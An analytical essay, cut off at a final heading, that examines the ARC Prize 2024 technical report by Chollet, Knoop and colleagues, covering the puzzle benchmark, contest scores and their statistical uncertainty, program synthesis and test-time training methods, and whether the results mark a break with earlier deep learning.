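# How François Chollet and Mike Knoop read ARC Prize 2024 progress in their technical report

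## The benchmark, the 2024 contest and the scores

In December 2024 François Chollet, Mike Knoop, Gregory Kamradt and Bryan Landers published a technical report on ARC Prize 2024, a contest for computer programs that solve visual puzzles. Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the puzzles in 2019. He and Knoop, a software entrepreneur, founded the contest, and Kamradt and Landers helped run it. The best score on a hidden set of puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5%, and the authors credit the rise to methods that adapt a system to each puzzle during solving. Nobody reached the 85% needed to win the grand prize. From this they conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can efficiently learn new skills, still needs new ideas.

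### The puzzles and what they are meant to measure

The benchmark is ARC-AGI-1, a set of 1,000 tasks that Chollet first called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each task starts with a few demonstration pairs (the median is three), each made up of an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver then gets a new input grid and must produce its output. Grids run up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours. In *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, Cole and Osman (2025) give an easy example in which every red cell gains four yellow cells at its corners, every blue cell gains four orange cells at its sides, and cyan and magenta cells stay the same.

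Guillermo Barbadillo, who came second in the contest, copied the scoring rule into his project notes, *Business Understanding*. A program makes two guesses for each test grid and scores a point only if at least one matches the right answer exactly. The final score is the share of test grids it got right. A few tasks have more than one test grid, so a score on 100 tasks need not be a whole number.

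In the 2019 paper that introduced the puzzles, Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. On this view, a system is more intelligent if it can master a wider range of unfamiliar tasks, if those tasks are less like anything it has met before, and if it needs less prior knowledge and practice to master them. The puzzle format follows from this definition. Every task has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help, and a solver's only practice on that rule is a handful of demonstration pairs.

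Chollet divided the tasks into a public training set of 400 easier ones, a public evaluation set of 400 harder ones, and two unpublished sets of 100 each. Scores on the private evaluation set determine the contest results. Testers use the semi-private evaluation set for commercial models, because they have to send the tasks to the provider's servers, where the provider could in principle see them.

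Human scores depend heavily on how they are measured. For *H-ARC* (2024), LeGris, Vong and colleagues recruited 1,729 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave most of them five tasks each from the two public sets. On the public evaluation set, the average worker solved 47.8% of tasks on the first attempt, 60.2% within two and 64.2% within three. About a quarter of the workers on that set dropped out early, and the two-attempt average ranges from 52.4% to 65.4% depending on how their missing answers are filled in. But 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one person, and Chollet and his co-authors cite this sort of figure. About ten people tried each task, so it reflects the best result among those ten rather than a typical person's performance.

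The 85% target came from an older and easier test, a New York University study in which people solved about 84% of 40 tasks drawn from the training set. The day after launch, ARC Prize (2024) admitted that its publicity had wrongly presented 85% as the human average on the public evaluation set. It corrected the claim and called the target "somewhat arbitrary". An average crowd worker would have scored well below that target.

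### The rules of the contest

ARC Prize 2024 ran from 11 June to 10 November on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Each entry had to attempt the 100 private tasks in under 12 hours on a single P100, a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, with no internet access. These limits allowed about seven minutes per task and about $10 of computing per entry. The ban on internet access ruled out GPT-4o, Claude and every other model that runs only on its maker's servers, though entrants could load models with downloadable weights. The first team to reach 85% would win a $600,000 grand prize. Another $50,000 was set aside for the top of the leaderboard and $75,000 for papers. Only teams that published their code could collect prize money.

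The organisers defended the tight limits on grounds of efficiency. They argued that with unlimited computing, a program could solve the tasks by brute-force search, which is not how people reason. They were stretching Chollet's definition of efficiency a little, because he defined it in terms of prior knowledge and experience, and a cap on computing limits neither directly. An entrant could spend any amount on training a model on millions of artificial puzzles beforehand and still comply.

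The organisers opened a second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, for people who wanted to test large commercial models. It allowed internet access and up to $10,000 of computing, roughly 1,000 times the contest's allowance, but offered no prizes. The organisers first ranked entries by their score on the public evaluation set and used the semi-private set as a check, but by December they were ranking by the semi-private score.

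### From 33% to 55.5%

When it announced the winners, ARC Prize (2024) counted 1,430 teams and 17,789 entries. These were the top scores on the private evaluation set:

| Team | Private evaluation set | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | 55.5% | none (code not published) |
| the ARChitects | 53.5% | $25,000 |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 40% | $10,000 |
| alijs | 40% | $5,000 |
| William Wu | 37% | $5,000 |
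| PoohAI | 37% | $5,000 |

In "33% to 55.5%", the first figure is the highest score any program had reached on the private evaluation set before the contest, and the second is the highest at its end. MindsAI achieved both scores. Its members in 2024 were Jack Cole, Mohamed Osman and Michael Hodel, and an early version of their system had won the 2023 ARCathon, a predecessor of ARC Prize. The team did not release its 2024 code and so won no prize. First prize went to the ARChitects, whose 53.5% is the highest contest score that an outsider can reproduce.

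The scores at the two ends of the range were achieved under different conditions. According to ARC Prize, the previous contest gave entrants a weaker processor for only five hours, and the leading 2023 program (which the organisers then put at 34%) used all of that time, "which is why we doubled compute for 2024". The larger allowance may therefore account for some of the 22.5 points. While the 2024 contest was still running, MindsAI climbed to 43%, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributed the gain largely to heavier computing in training and at test time, as far as could be judged from outside (*On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, 2024).

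In their later account of the method, however, Cole and Osman report that one version scored 39% on the private set in two hours on a P100, a budget much nearer to the 2023 limits. That suggests better training and methods account for some of the improvement, though a lead of six tasks in a hundred is weak evidence. The same paper gives the team's best private-set score of 2024 as 58%, while the organisers' results list 55.5%.

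ARC-AGI-Pub looked like this when the technical report came out:

| Entry | Semi-private evaluation set | Public evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Berman | 53.6% | 58.5% |
| Akyürek et al. (MIT and Cornell) | 47.5% | 62.8% |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 43% | 42% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 18% | 21% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 21% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 5% | 9% |
| Google Gemini 1.5 | 4.5% | 8% |

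The lower four rows are commercial models used largely as released, and the upper three are systems that people built around a model. Berman and Greenblatt had a model write and revise many small programs for each task (program synthesis). The MIT and Cornell entry relied on test-time training, or further training on a task's own demonstration pairs before answering. The technical report credits this entry to Akyürek and colleagues, but ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes it as a joint submission that combined the work of two research groups. Before the end of the month, OpenAI's o3 outscored all of them, with 75.7% on the semi-private set (ARC Prize, 2024).

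The table favours the upper rows, though probably only slightly, because the organisers gave the four commercial models one attempt at each task and contest entries two. In figures that LeGris and colleagues compiled for the public evaluation set, a second attempt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 19.3% to 20.7% and that of Greenblatt's system from 38.5% to 42%. People gain more from a second attempt, about 12 points.

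The organisers were surprised that the two leaderboards ended so close, at 55.5% and 53.6%, when one allowed 1,000 times as much computing. But the two scores come from different sets of 100 tasks, and nobody had matched the sets for difficulty.

### How firm the numbers are

A hundred tasks is a small sample. The calculation below is this writer's, not the technical report's. If the private tasks are independent draws from a large pool of similar tasks, the standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share solved and n is the number of tasks. This is roughly how far luck in the draw typically shifts the score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same formula to a 164-question coding test and gets 4 points at 50% accuracy. On 100 tasks, the formula gives 5.0 points for a score of 55.5% and 4.7 for 33%. Greenblatt had also quoted 5 points for his own test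 on 100 tasks.

The standard error of the difference between those two scores is 6.8 points if they are treated as separate samples. The 22.5-point rise is 3.3 times that, well beyond what noise would explain. MindsAI's two-point lead over the ARChitects is less than a third of one standard error. The 13.5-point gap between the ARChitects and Barbadillo is borderline, at 1.9 standard errors, and the differences among the places below are too small to be statistically distinguishable.

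All these programs faced the same 100 tasks, however, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing such systems question by question, because luck in which tasks were drawn partly cancels out. This requires task-by-task results, but the extreme cases can be worked out without them. The case most favourable to MindsAI is that it solved everything the ARChitects solved and two tasks more. The teams would then differ on only two tasks, both in MindsAI's favour, and two coin tosses land the same way half the time. For the rise in MindsAI's score, the least favourable case is that the 2024 system failed every task its predecessor had solved, and even then the rise would be about 2.5 standard errors. The improvement is therefore real however the solved tasks overlap, but the scores can't settle the order of the top two teams. These calculations assume that the tasks are independent,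 which is somewhat generous, since tasks that share ideas would widen all the margins of error.

The technical report also acknowledges problems other than sampling error. The private evaluation set had not changed since 2019, and by the report's estimate the organisers of successive contests had returned about 10,000 scores on it. Each score leaks a little information about the tasks. A team that tries two variants of its program and keeps the one that scored higher has slightly fitted the program to those 100 tasks, and after enough rounds the score overstates how well the program would do on new ones. The estimate may be low, because ARC Prize counted 17,789 entries in 2024 alone. Nobody has measured how much the leak raised scores. Mitchell proposed changing the hidden tasks repeatedly. The organisers promised a new benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, partly because brute-force search had long since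 solved many of the old tasks.

The other flaw they admit is that the subsets differ in difficulty, although Chollet meant all the evaluation sets to be equally hard. The clearest sign is the performance of icecuber, the program that won the 2020 contest, which the organisers ran again to calibrate the new leaderboard. It solved 39% of the public evaluation set but only 17% of the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives several possible reasons, including small samples, public answers in models' training data, programs tuned to the public tasks, and easier public tasks. In 2020 icecuber scored about 21% on the private set, so the semi-private and private sets may be similar in difficulty, though this comparison rests on one program. MindsAI's 55.5% and the crowd workers' 60.2% are not directly comparable either, because the workers' figure comes from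 the public evaluation set, which is probably easier.

To catch inflated scores on ARC-AGI-Pub, Chollet and Knoop use a rule of thumb that treats a result as overfit when its public and semi-private scores differ by more than 10 points. The second-placed entry, by Akyürek and colleagues, exceeds that limit, but the technical report still lists it. It scored 62.8% on the public set and 47.5% on the semi-private set, a gap of 15.3 points. By the same rough arithmetic as before, that is 2.8 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Easier public tasks could account for part of the gap, but Berman's gap on the same two sets was only 4.9 points, and Greenblatt scored one point higher on the supposedly harder semi-private set. The 47.5% is therefore the more reliable of the entry's two scores.

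## How the three kinds of method work

Chollet, Knoop and their co-authors sort the 2024 systems into program synthesis, test-time training, and combinations of the two. A small invented task illustrates each one. Its hidden rule is to mirror the grid from left to right and turn blue cells red. B, G and R stand for blue, green and red, and a dot is an empty cell.

```
         Pair 1     Pair 2     Pair 3     Test
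Input    B . .      G . B      . B .      B B .
         B G .      . . B      G . .      . G .
         B . .      . . .      . B B      . . B

Output   . . R      R . G      . R .        ?
         . G R      R . .      . . G
         . . R      . . .      R R .
```

The right answer is a grid with rows ". R R", ". G ." and "R . .". A program synthesis system produces this grid by writing the rule as a program and running it. Researchers call this induction. A system that outputs the grid without writing any rule does transduction, and test-time training is a way to improve transduction.

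### Program synthesis

The oldest approach needs no machine learning. A programmer writes a domain-specific language (DSL), a small set of grid operations such as "mirror left to right", "rotate by half a turn" and "turn blue into red", and the computer tries them all. Suppose there are 100 operations and no single one reproduces all three outputs. The computer then tries the 10,000 chains of two. "Rotate by half a turn, then turn blue into red" gets pair 1 right, because that grid looks the same when flipped top to bottom, but it fails on pair 2. "Mirror left to right, then turn blue into red" fits all three pairs, so the system runs it on the test grid and submits the result.

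The number of possible programs grows rapidly as rules get longer. With 100 operations to choose from, there are 100⁴, or 100 million, chains of four operations and 10 billion chains of five. The contest allows about seven minutes per task, so checking 100 million programs would require a rate of roughly 230,000 a second. Adding more specialised operations shortens the chains but increases the number of options at each step. Recolouring alone can take up 90 operations, since each of the ten colours can change to any of the other nine.

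A language model can propose likely programs instead. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Ryan Greenblatt (2024) describes showing GPT-4o each task as an image and as text, and sampling about 5,000 Python programs that try to implement the rule. The system runs each program on the demonstration pairs and picks the 12 most promising. It then shows GPT-4o their outputs next to the correct ones, and GPT-4o writes about 3,000 attempted repairs. On the invented task, the half-turn program would be a natural candidate for repair because it already gets one pair right. The system then chooses the answer by a vote among the programs that fit every pair.

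Greenblatt tested this on 100 public evaluation tasks. Sampling alone solved 37%, and the repairs brought that to 50% with three guesses per task, or 48% with the contest's two. Each doubling of the samples added only about 3 points, and Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without repairs would have taken 100,000 programs per task. Many of the failures came from GPT-4o misreading the colours in larger grids and making off-by-one errors in its code, and had little to do with finding the rule.

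Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* took repair further. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a first batch of Python functions, and the system ranks them by how many demonstration outputs they reproduce exactly, then by how many cells they get right. The model then revises the best ones, for up to four generations and 500 functions. Some prompts combine several functions that succeed on different pairs, so that the only function that solves pair 3 isn't passed over for thirty that solve pairs 1 and 2.

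The evidence that the extra generations help is weak. On 60 training tasks, four generations of 50 functions solved 45, and one generation of 200 solved 42. A three-task difference could easily be due to chance. Berman also notes that 19 of the 45 solutions came from the later generations, but a larger first batch might have found many of those too.

Simon Ouellette keeps the DSL and uses a neural network to decide the order of the search. The network uses the demonstration pairs to estimate how likely each operation is to come next. If it gives "mirror" a probability of 0.3 as the first step and "turn blue into red" 0.5 after that, the whole chain has a probability of 0.15. At most six chains can be that likely, so a search in order of probability finds this one almost at once. But a rule to which the network gives a very low probability may still be as hard to find as it was with blind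 search.

### Test-time training

Before the test, entrants using test-time training take a language model with downloadable weights and fine-tune it on ARC-like tasks, so that it learns to read grids and output them cell by cell. Much of the training data comes from RE-ARC, a set of programs by Michael Hodel that can generate any number of new examples of the 400 public training tasks. If its weights aren't updated further, the model still fails most of the evaluation tasks.

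The next step is to build a training set from the task itself. On the invented task, the system hides the output of pair 3, shows the model pairs 1 and 2, and trains it to predict the hidden grid. It then does the same with each of the other pairs. Three choices of hidden pair, two orders for the remaining pairs and eight ways of rotating or reflecting the grids give 48 small exercises, and swapping colours gives far more. The rules in these exercises are closely related to the original but not always identical to it. After a quarter turn, "mirror left to right" becomes "mirror top to bottom", and after a swap of blue and yellow, the rule recolours yellow cells.

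The model is then briefly fine-tuned, usually by training a small set of added weights called an adapter, before it predicts the output for the real test grid. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) tested a one-billion-parameter model on 80 public evaluation tasks, removing parts of the method to see which mattered. With the full method, the model solved about six times as many tasks as it did without test-time training. It solved 16 fewer tasks without the rotations, reflections and colour swaps, 11 fewer when trained on isolated input-output pairs with no other pairs shown for context, and 7 fewer when all the tasks shared one adapter.

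The paper gives the sixfold rise as 5% to 29%, but these figures appear to be task counts mislabeled as percentages. It also describes a loss of 16 tasks as a 55% drop, which is only correct if the full method solved 29 of the 80 tasks, or 36%. On all 400 public evaluation tasks, test-time training and voting together raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score from 18.3% to 47.1%.

The ARChitects' ablation separates the training from what happens after it. In *Boosting Performance on ARC is a Matter of Perspective* (2025), Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann added one component at a time and measured the share of the 400 public evaluation tasks solved within two guesses:

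| System | 3-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on RE-ARC only | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| + test-time training | 40.9% | 44.5% |
| + one candidate from each of 16 transformed versions | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| + scoring every candidate under 16 transformations | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| + wider search for candidates | 61.4% | 71.6% |

For the larger model, test-time training adds 26.2 points, and the three later steps together add 27.1. The split would probably change if the components were added in a different order, but about half of the improvement comes from how the system generates and chooses answers, which the label "test-time training" doesn't cover. Cole and Osman report something similar for MindsAI, where they added the parts in the opposite order. Answering transformed versions of a task and voting raised private-set accuracy 2.6-fold, and test-time training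 raised it a further threefold.

The choosing step relies on a simple idea, that a correct answer should still look right when the whole task is rotated or recoloured. For each candidate grid s, the system computes

score(s) = P₁(s) × P₂(s) × … × P₁₆(s),

where Pⱼ(s) is the probability that the model assigns to the candidate when both the task and the candidate have gone through transformation j. Suppose the model proposes the right answer to the invented task and also the half-turn answer. Over three transformations the wrong grid might get 0.60, 0.02 and 0.50, and the right one 0.30, 0.35 and 0.30. The wrong grid has the higher average, but its product is 0.006 against 0.032, so a single very low probability sinks it.

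Franzen and colleagues support this with a known theorem. It measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a predicted probability distribution is from the true one. If P̄ is the normalised geometric mean of the m separate predictions, then

error(P̄) = average error of the m predictions + log Z,

where Z is the sum of the unnormalised geometric means over all possible grids. Z is at most 1, so log Z is zero or negative, and it falls as the predictions disagree more. Multiplying therefore does at least as well as picking one transformation at random. But so does plain averaging, because this measure of error is convex, and the theorem alone can't say which is better. The case for multiplying is experimental: it solved 71.6% of tasks, and averaging solved 66.6%.

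To find candidates, the system builds output grids cell by cell and abandons any partial grid whose probability falls below a threshold. At a threshold of 9%, the correct grid was among the candidates for 76.0% of tasks, and the scoring step selected it for 71.6%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% raised the first figure to 83.5% but the second only to 71.8%, because the bottleneck was now choosing the correct grid from the candidates. The running time rose from about 21 hours to 135.

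The entry that won the contest was cruder than the 2025 version. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann explain in *The LLM ARChitect* that they split the hidden tasks into two halves, one per processor, and fine-tuned one model on each half. In their trials, fine-tuning separately for every task raised the score slightly, but not enough to justify the time. The system with the highest reproducible contest score therefore adapted to about 50 puzzles at once, and the description of a model adjusting to each puzzle in turn fits the 2025 version better.

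Clément Bonnet and Matthew Macfarlane tried a variant that leaves the model's weights unchanged. An encoder network turns each demonstration pair into a list of numbers, which is a point in a latent space, and the system averages these points. A decoder network takes a point and an input grid and produces an output grid. At test time, the system adjusts the averaged point by gradient steps so that the decoder reproduces the known outputs as closely as possible, then applies it to the test grid. On the invented task, it would search for a point that makes the decoder mirror and recolour. The point is like a program because the same point should apply to every input, but it can't be read as code.

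### What combining the two adds

Programs have a major advantage over predicted grids because a system can check them against the demonstrations. If a program reproduces all the demonstration outputs, it is probably right, and if none does, the system can detect that it has failed. A transductive model always produces an answer but can't check it this way. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore combine the two methods in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, trying induction first and using transduction when no program fits.

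Their experiment also tested whether the two approaches solve different tasks. They wrote Python solutions to 100 training tasks by hand, each with code for generating new inputs, and had a language model mix and vary them into 100,000 new tasks. They then fine-tuned two copies of the same eight-billion-parameter model on these tasks, one to write the program (induction) and one to output the grid (transduction). In one run on the 400 public evaluation tasks, induction solved 18.8%, transduction 15.3% and the combination 26.5%.

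If the combination solved only tasks that at least one of its parts could solve, both parts solved at most 18.8 + 15.3 − 26.5, or 7.6%, of the tasks. Each part therefore failed on more than half of the tasks the other solved. Any two models will differ somewhat by luck, so Li and colleagues retrained both kinds many times from different random starting points. Only models of the same kind consistently solved similar tasks. Induction did better on tasks that needed exact computation or several concepts chained together, and transduction did better on fuzzier visual patterns.

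The scores rose with more data, test-time training for the transductive model, and up to 20,000 sampled programs per task. Franzen and colleagues quote the updated results as 38% for induction, 43% for transduction and 56.75% for the two together, nearly 14 percentage points higher than transduction alone.

Adding program synthesis helps less as transduction improves. Akyürek and colleagues applied their own version of test-time training to Li's transductive model and raised its score to 53.0%. The original model had solved 42.2% of the tasks that program synthesis solved, and the improved one solved 73.5% of them. If program synthesis still solved 38% of all tasks, the 26.5% of those that the improved model missed would add about 10 points, for an expected combined score of 63%. The paper's table lists 62.8%, and its text gives 61.9%.

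Chollet and his co-authors attribute the difference between program search and test-time training to how each recombines known operations to solve new tasks. In their view, program search combines a few general operations in long chains, while test-time training makes shallow combinations of many specialised ones. For the invented task, a DSL search has to select "mirror" and "recolour" from a short list and combine them. A fine-tuned model may already have something close to "mirror and recolour" in its weights after training on hundreds of thousands of practice grids, and need only a small adjustment to bring it out.

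The finding that induction is better at chaining concepts fits this account. The jump from 42.2% to 73.5% fits less well, because better training let the transductive model solve most of the tasks that were supposed to suit induction. None of these experiments examined how deeply a network combines concepts internally, so the account is a plausible analogy rather than a result.

### Did the top entries use both?

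The technical report also claims that all the top entries combined induction with transduction, and that either one alone reached only about 40%, but the entrants' own papers contradict this.

The ARChitects' system, which scored 53.5%, is transductive throughout. In the pipeline that Franzen and colleagues describe, programs are used only during preparation, when RE-ARC's generators produced training examples. A version that finished just after the deadline scored 56.5%.

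Berman's entry, which scored 53.6%, is entirely inductive. It runs its two best Python functions on the test grid and submits their outputs as its two guesses. It uses no fine-tuning and doesn't predict grids directly. Berman chose functions because, unlike grids, they "can be executed and verified for correctness". ARC Prize described the entry the same way two weeks after the technical report came out.

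MindsAI, which scored 55.5%, seems to have used the same kind of method as the ARChitects. The team has not published its contest code, but Cole and Osman's paper describes a neural network with test-time training and voting, and Li and colleagues cite the team as advocates of transduction. The clearest example of a combined system near the top is the joint MIT and Cornell entry, which scored 47.5%, less than either Berman or the ARChitects. Barbadillo's entry, which scored 40%, may be another. His *Solution Summary* centres on one model trained for several ARC-related tasks and then fine-tuned at test time, and the technical report says he also used program synthesis.

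The figure of 40% probably comes from Li's experiment, where induction scored 38% and transduction 43%. Those scores come from one eight-billion-parameter model on the public evaluation set, and they don't set an upper limit for either method. The claim could still hold if test-time training counts as a kind of induction, since it fits the model's weights to the demonstration pairs much as a search fits a program. Transduction with test-time training would then already be a combination, however, and the 43% that Li's team got from it would not be a score for transduction alone.

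## Do the results show a break with earlier deep learning?

In the January 2025 text of the technical report, Chollet, Knoop and their co-authors contrast their three categories of approach with the "classical deep learning paradigm", in which developers train a model once and then use it with its weights fixed. They never use the phrase "new paradigm", and make the narrower claim that scores rose in the 2024 contest because entrants stopped treating a model as finished before the test began. ARC Prize (2025) did write of a "new paradigm" a year later, but it was referring to commercial AI reasoning systems, which work through a problem at length before answering.

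### From "stalled" to "no longer stalled"

Both founders had taken a position before the contest produced any results. On launch day in June 2024, Chollet said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a large language model is a "big interpolative memory", which answers by blending patterns it has stored. Knoop argued that progress towards AGI had stalled, and the abstract of his July talk, Arize's *Zapier Founder Mike Knoop on Automation to AGI*, opens with those words. He was more precise four weeks into the contest, in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *The ARC Prize*. He said that narrow skills had improved a great deal, but that generality, the ability to pick up an unfamiliar task quickly, had stalled "over the last 3 or 4 years".

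Knoop and Chollet (2024) gave the fullest statement on 24 October, in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*. Chollet compared a language model to a database of small programs, with the prompt as the query. He argued that if no stored program fits, the model fails, however easy the problem. One of his examples was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. Models could decode it for shifts that are common online but failed on unusual ones. He called this a limitation "of all deep learning" and proposed searching through discrete programs, using a neural network to narrow the search. Knoop noted that the top score had risen by "20%+" since June, but thought that "conceptual progress has been limited".

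Six weeks later, on 6 December, Knoop announced the ARC Prize winners and wrote that "AGI progress is no longer stalled. But we still need new ideas." Little of this change of mind can be due to scores, because most of the rise had happened by October. But the main papers on test-time training and on combining it with program synthesis appeared in between. Knoop had also reclassified OpenAI's o1, which he described in October as "not a departure from the broader paradigm" of putting more into the training data. In December he listed it with AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, as an example of AI "moving beyond pure deep learning". The public-set score he had for o1-preview was 21% on both dates.

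The authors don't set out their case step by step, but it depends on four claims:

1. Progress stalled from 2020 to early 2024 because the field only scaled up models.
2. Static models can't handle new tasks.
3. Adapting to each task at test time caused the 2024 rise.
4. Ideas mattered more than computing power.

### Why progress was slow before 2024

As evidence of a stall, Knoop recalls in Sequoia Capital's *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI* that he found AI was reaching human level on other tests faster and faster while gains on ARC were slowing. The best private-set score rose from about 20% in 2020 to 33% before the 2024 contest. Larger and better-trained language models did make some gains in those years, from 0% for GPT-3 to 21% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet by Chollet's figures, but these were small for the money spent.

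The 33% record fits this account poorly because it seems to come from the same method credited with ending the stalled years. The record belongs to MindsAI, whose 2023 system was already an early version of Cole and Osman's test-time fine-tuning approach. MindsAI's early use of fine-tuning also conflicts with the technical report's statement that all top approaches before 2024 relied on program search.

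*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a later, game-based version of the benchmark, more defensibly calls brute-force search the "dominant style" for three years after the 2020 contest. At least one team already had the idea of fine-tuning at test time, so the first claim has to be about what most people were trying. One small team's work doesn't refute a claim about a whole field, and Cole and Osman don't break down their 2023 score, so fine-tuning may have contributed little to it.

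Lack of attention may also explain part of the slow progress. The 2020 contest offered $20,000, the two ARCathons $100,000 each, and the 2024 contest more than $1 million. Knoop said in the October talk that fewer than one in ten of the researchers he met in the San Francisco Bay Area had heard of the benchmark. The top score had reached 39% two weeks after the 2024 launch, which left very little time to invent anything, so some of the early gain probably came from existing programs and the larger computing allowance. But lack of attention can't be the whole explanation, because 913 teams entered in 2020, compared with 1,430 in 2024.

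Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Knoop for The Cognitive Revolution, completely rejected the idea that progress had stalled. After three years of heavy practical use, he found the models' progress in reasoning "unmistakable". He and Knoop were partly talking about different things, since a model can become far more useful without getting much better at unfamiliar puzzles. Labenz agreed that the models' trouble with ARC seemed important.

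### How far static models get

Chollet and his co-authors write that no static transduction method scores above 11%. But their own leaderboard lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14% on the semi-private set, in a test where the model was shown each task and asked for the output grid.

The 11% might refer to a different set of tasks. It can't be the public evaluation set, where two teams' fine-tuned models scored 18.3% before any test-time training. That leaves the private set, which Claude never attempted. Cole and Osman later published private-set scores for three sizes of their model, each with two hours on the contest's processor:

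| Model | Static, one pass | With transformed copies and voting | With test-time training as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, about 10% of the training data | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Base, all of the training data | 5% | 13% | 39% |
| Large, about 10% of the training data | 10% | 18% | 26% |

The first column is consistent with a ceiling of 11%, but the second is not, even though the weights are still frozen and the system only runs the same model on rotated and reflected copies of the task. So the 11% figure could be right for a single pass through the model on the private set, but it is wrong as a general statement about static transduction.

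Correcting it doesn't weaken the argument much. Static models in 2024 scored between 5% and 21%, depending on the model and the set, while the best adaptive systems scored above 50%. Later small models show the same gap. According to the release notes for *arc tiny transformer models*, a network of 50 million parameters scores 9.0% on the public set when static, and 47.75% with test-time training and 128 candidate answers from transformed copies. As with the 2024 systems, some of that gain comes from the extra candidates.

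Greenblatt's objection is harder to answer. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he quoted Chollet's remark that models such as ChatGPT fail because they are "basically frozen at inference time", and asked whether it still made sense. His own system, which used an unmodified GPT-4o, scored 43% on the semi-private set. Chollet can fairly reply that the system as a whole wasn't static, because it searched through thousands of programs for each task. But on that account the adaptation happens in the search around the model, so a frozen network can be the main component of a system that solves new tasks, and the limitation lies in asking it for one immediate answer.

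If fixed weights were the general obstacle to learning new tasks, test-time training should also help a lot outside grid puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues tried it on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 kinds of language and logic problem, with ten solved examples of each. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.8%. Twelve kinds of problem improved by at least two points, and two got worse by at least that much. One of those two, evaluating Boolean expressions (chains of true and false joined by "and", "or" and "not"), fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. The average gain is much smaller than on ARC, where accuracy without test-time training is lower, and where rotations and colour swaps multiply the training examples.

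### What caused the rise

Systems lose a large part of their score when researchers switch test-time training off, so it clearly matters within a given program. But this doesn't show that test-time training raised the record from 33% to 55.5%. MindsAI set both scores, apparently with test-time training each time, so something else must account for at least part of the difference. Cole and Osman attribute the gap between their 39% version and their best one to "more optimizations and extended ARC training", which is ordinary deep-learning work.

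Most of the other ingredients are also old. Fine-tuning and data augmentation were routine long before 2024. Li's team generated about 400,000 artificial tasks, and *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) notes that the highest-scoring systems of both 2024 and 2025 trained on generated tasks. A critic could say that the entrants covered the test in advance with enough similar material, which is what Chollet accuses language-model developers of doing. The best reply is that this coverage wasn't enough, because the same models still failed most evaluation tasks until they trained on the demonstration pairs.

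Training at test time was not a new idea either. Akyürek and colleagues trace it to Léon Bottou and Vladimir Vapnik's 1992 work on local learning, in which the learner adjusts itself after seeing the item it has to classify, and to Thorsten Joachims's 1999 text classifiers. In 2020 Yu Sun and colleagues applied it to neural networks. Their image classifier updated its weights on each test image by doing an exercise built from the image alone, with no label. Akyürek's team added the idea of building the exercises from a task's solved examples.

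Test-time training is hard to present as a departure from deep learning, because Sun's system was already a deep network. The idea's age alone wouldn't rule out a break. According to Knoop, deep learning itself took off in the 2010s when cheap graphics processors let existing methods work.

Brute-force search also did well. The entry by alijs, which searched through combinations of hand-written operations, scored 40%, about twice what the 2020 winner scored with the same general technique. It tied with Barbadillo's entry, which did use test-time training, so the ARChitects' lead over brute force is as borderline as their lead over Barbadillo. Brute-force search also adapts to each task, in the sense that it looks for a program that fits the task's demonstrations. If that counts as adaptation, the 2020 winner adapted too, and adaptation can't be what was new in 2024. If only weight updates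 count, what was new is that entrants kept training their neural networks for longer than usual.

In their survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) take the 2024 results as proof that adaptation is essential. They write that every team in the top 50 scored above 40% and used some form of adaptation. The claim about scores is wrong, because fourth and fifth place scored 37% in the official results. The claim about methods appears in the same sentence, so it needs a more reliable source. They also write that pure transduction levels off at around 40%, but the table directly below lists one such system at 80%.

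People often cite another number in favour of brute force. According to ARC Prize, 49% of the private tasks in the 2020 contest were solved by at least one team, and all of those teams used some kind of brute-force search. This figure combines the results of many entries. If three programs each solve 20 tasks out of 100, together they solve 20 if they solve the same ones and 60 if they share none, but the best single score is 20 in both cases. Hundreds of teams also made hundreds of guesses at each task, and the count includes any task where one of them was right. An entrant in 2024 had two guesses per task and no way of knowing which of the hundreds to submit.

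In October Knoop and Chollet had treated the figure as within reach. Knoop spoke of an "ensemble" that could solve nearly half the tasks, and Chollet said at least 50% was feasible with brute force alone. Their view had some basis, because a system can check programs against the demonstration pairs and throw out most of the wrong ones. It would still fail tasks where several programs fit every pair but give different answers, and it would have to finish all its searches within 12 hours. The 40% scored by alijs is the best evidence of what one such entry could achieve.

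The 49% is evidence about the benchmark, and in December Knoop cited it as a sign that many tasks carry little information about general intelligence. It also limits what the top score can prove. MindsAI's 55.5% must include at least six or seven tasks that no 2020 entry had solved and could include as many as 51, but the published totals don't narrow that range.

### Ideas or computing power

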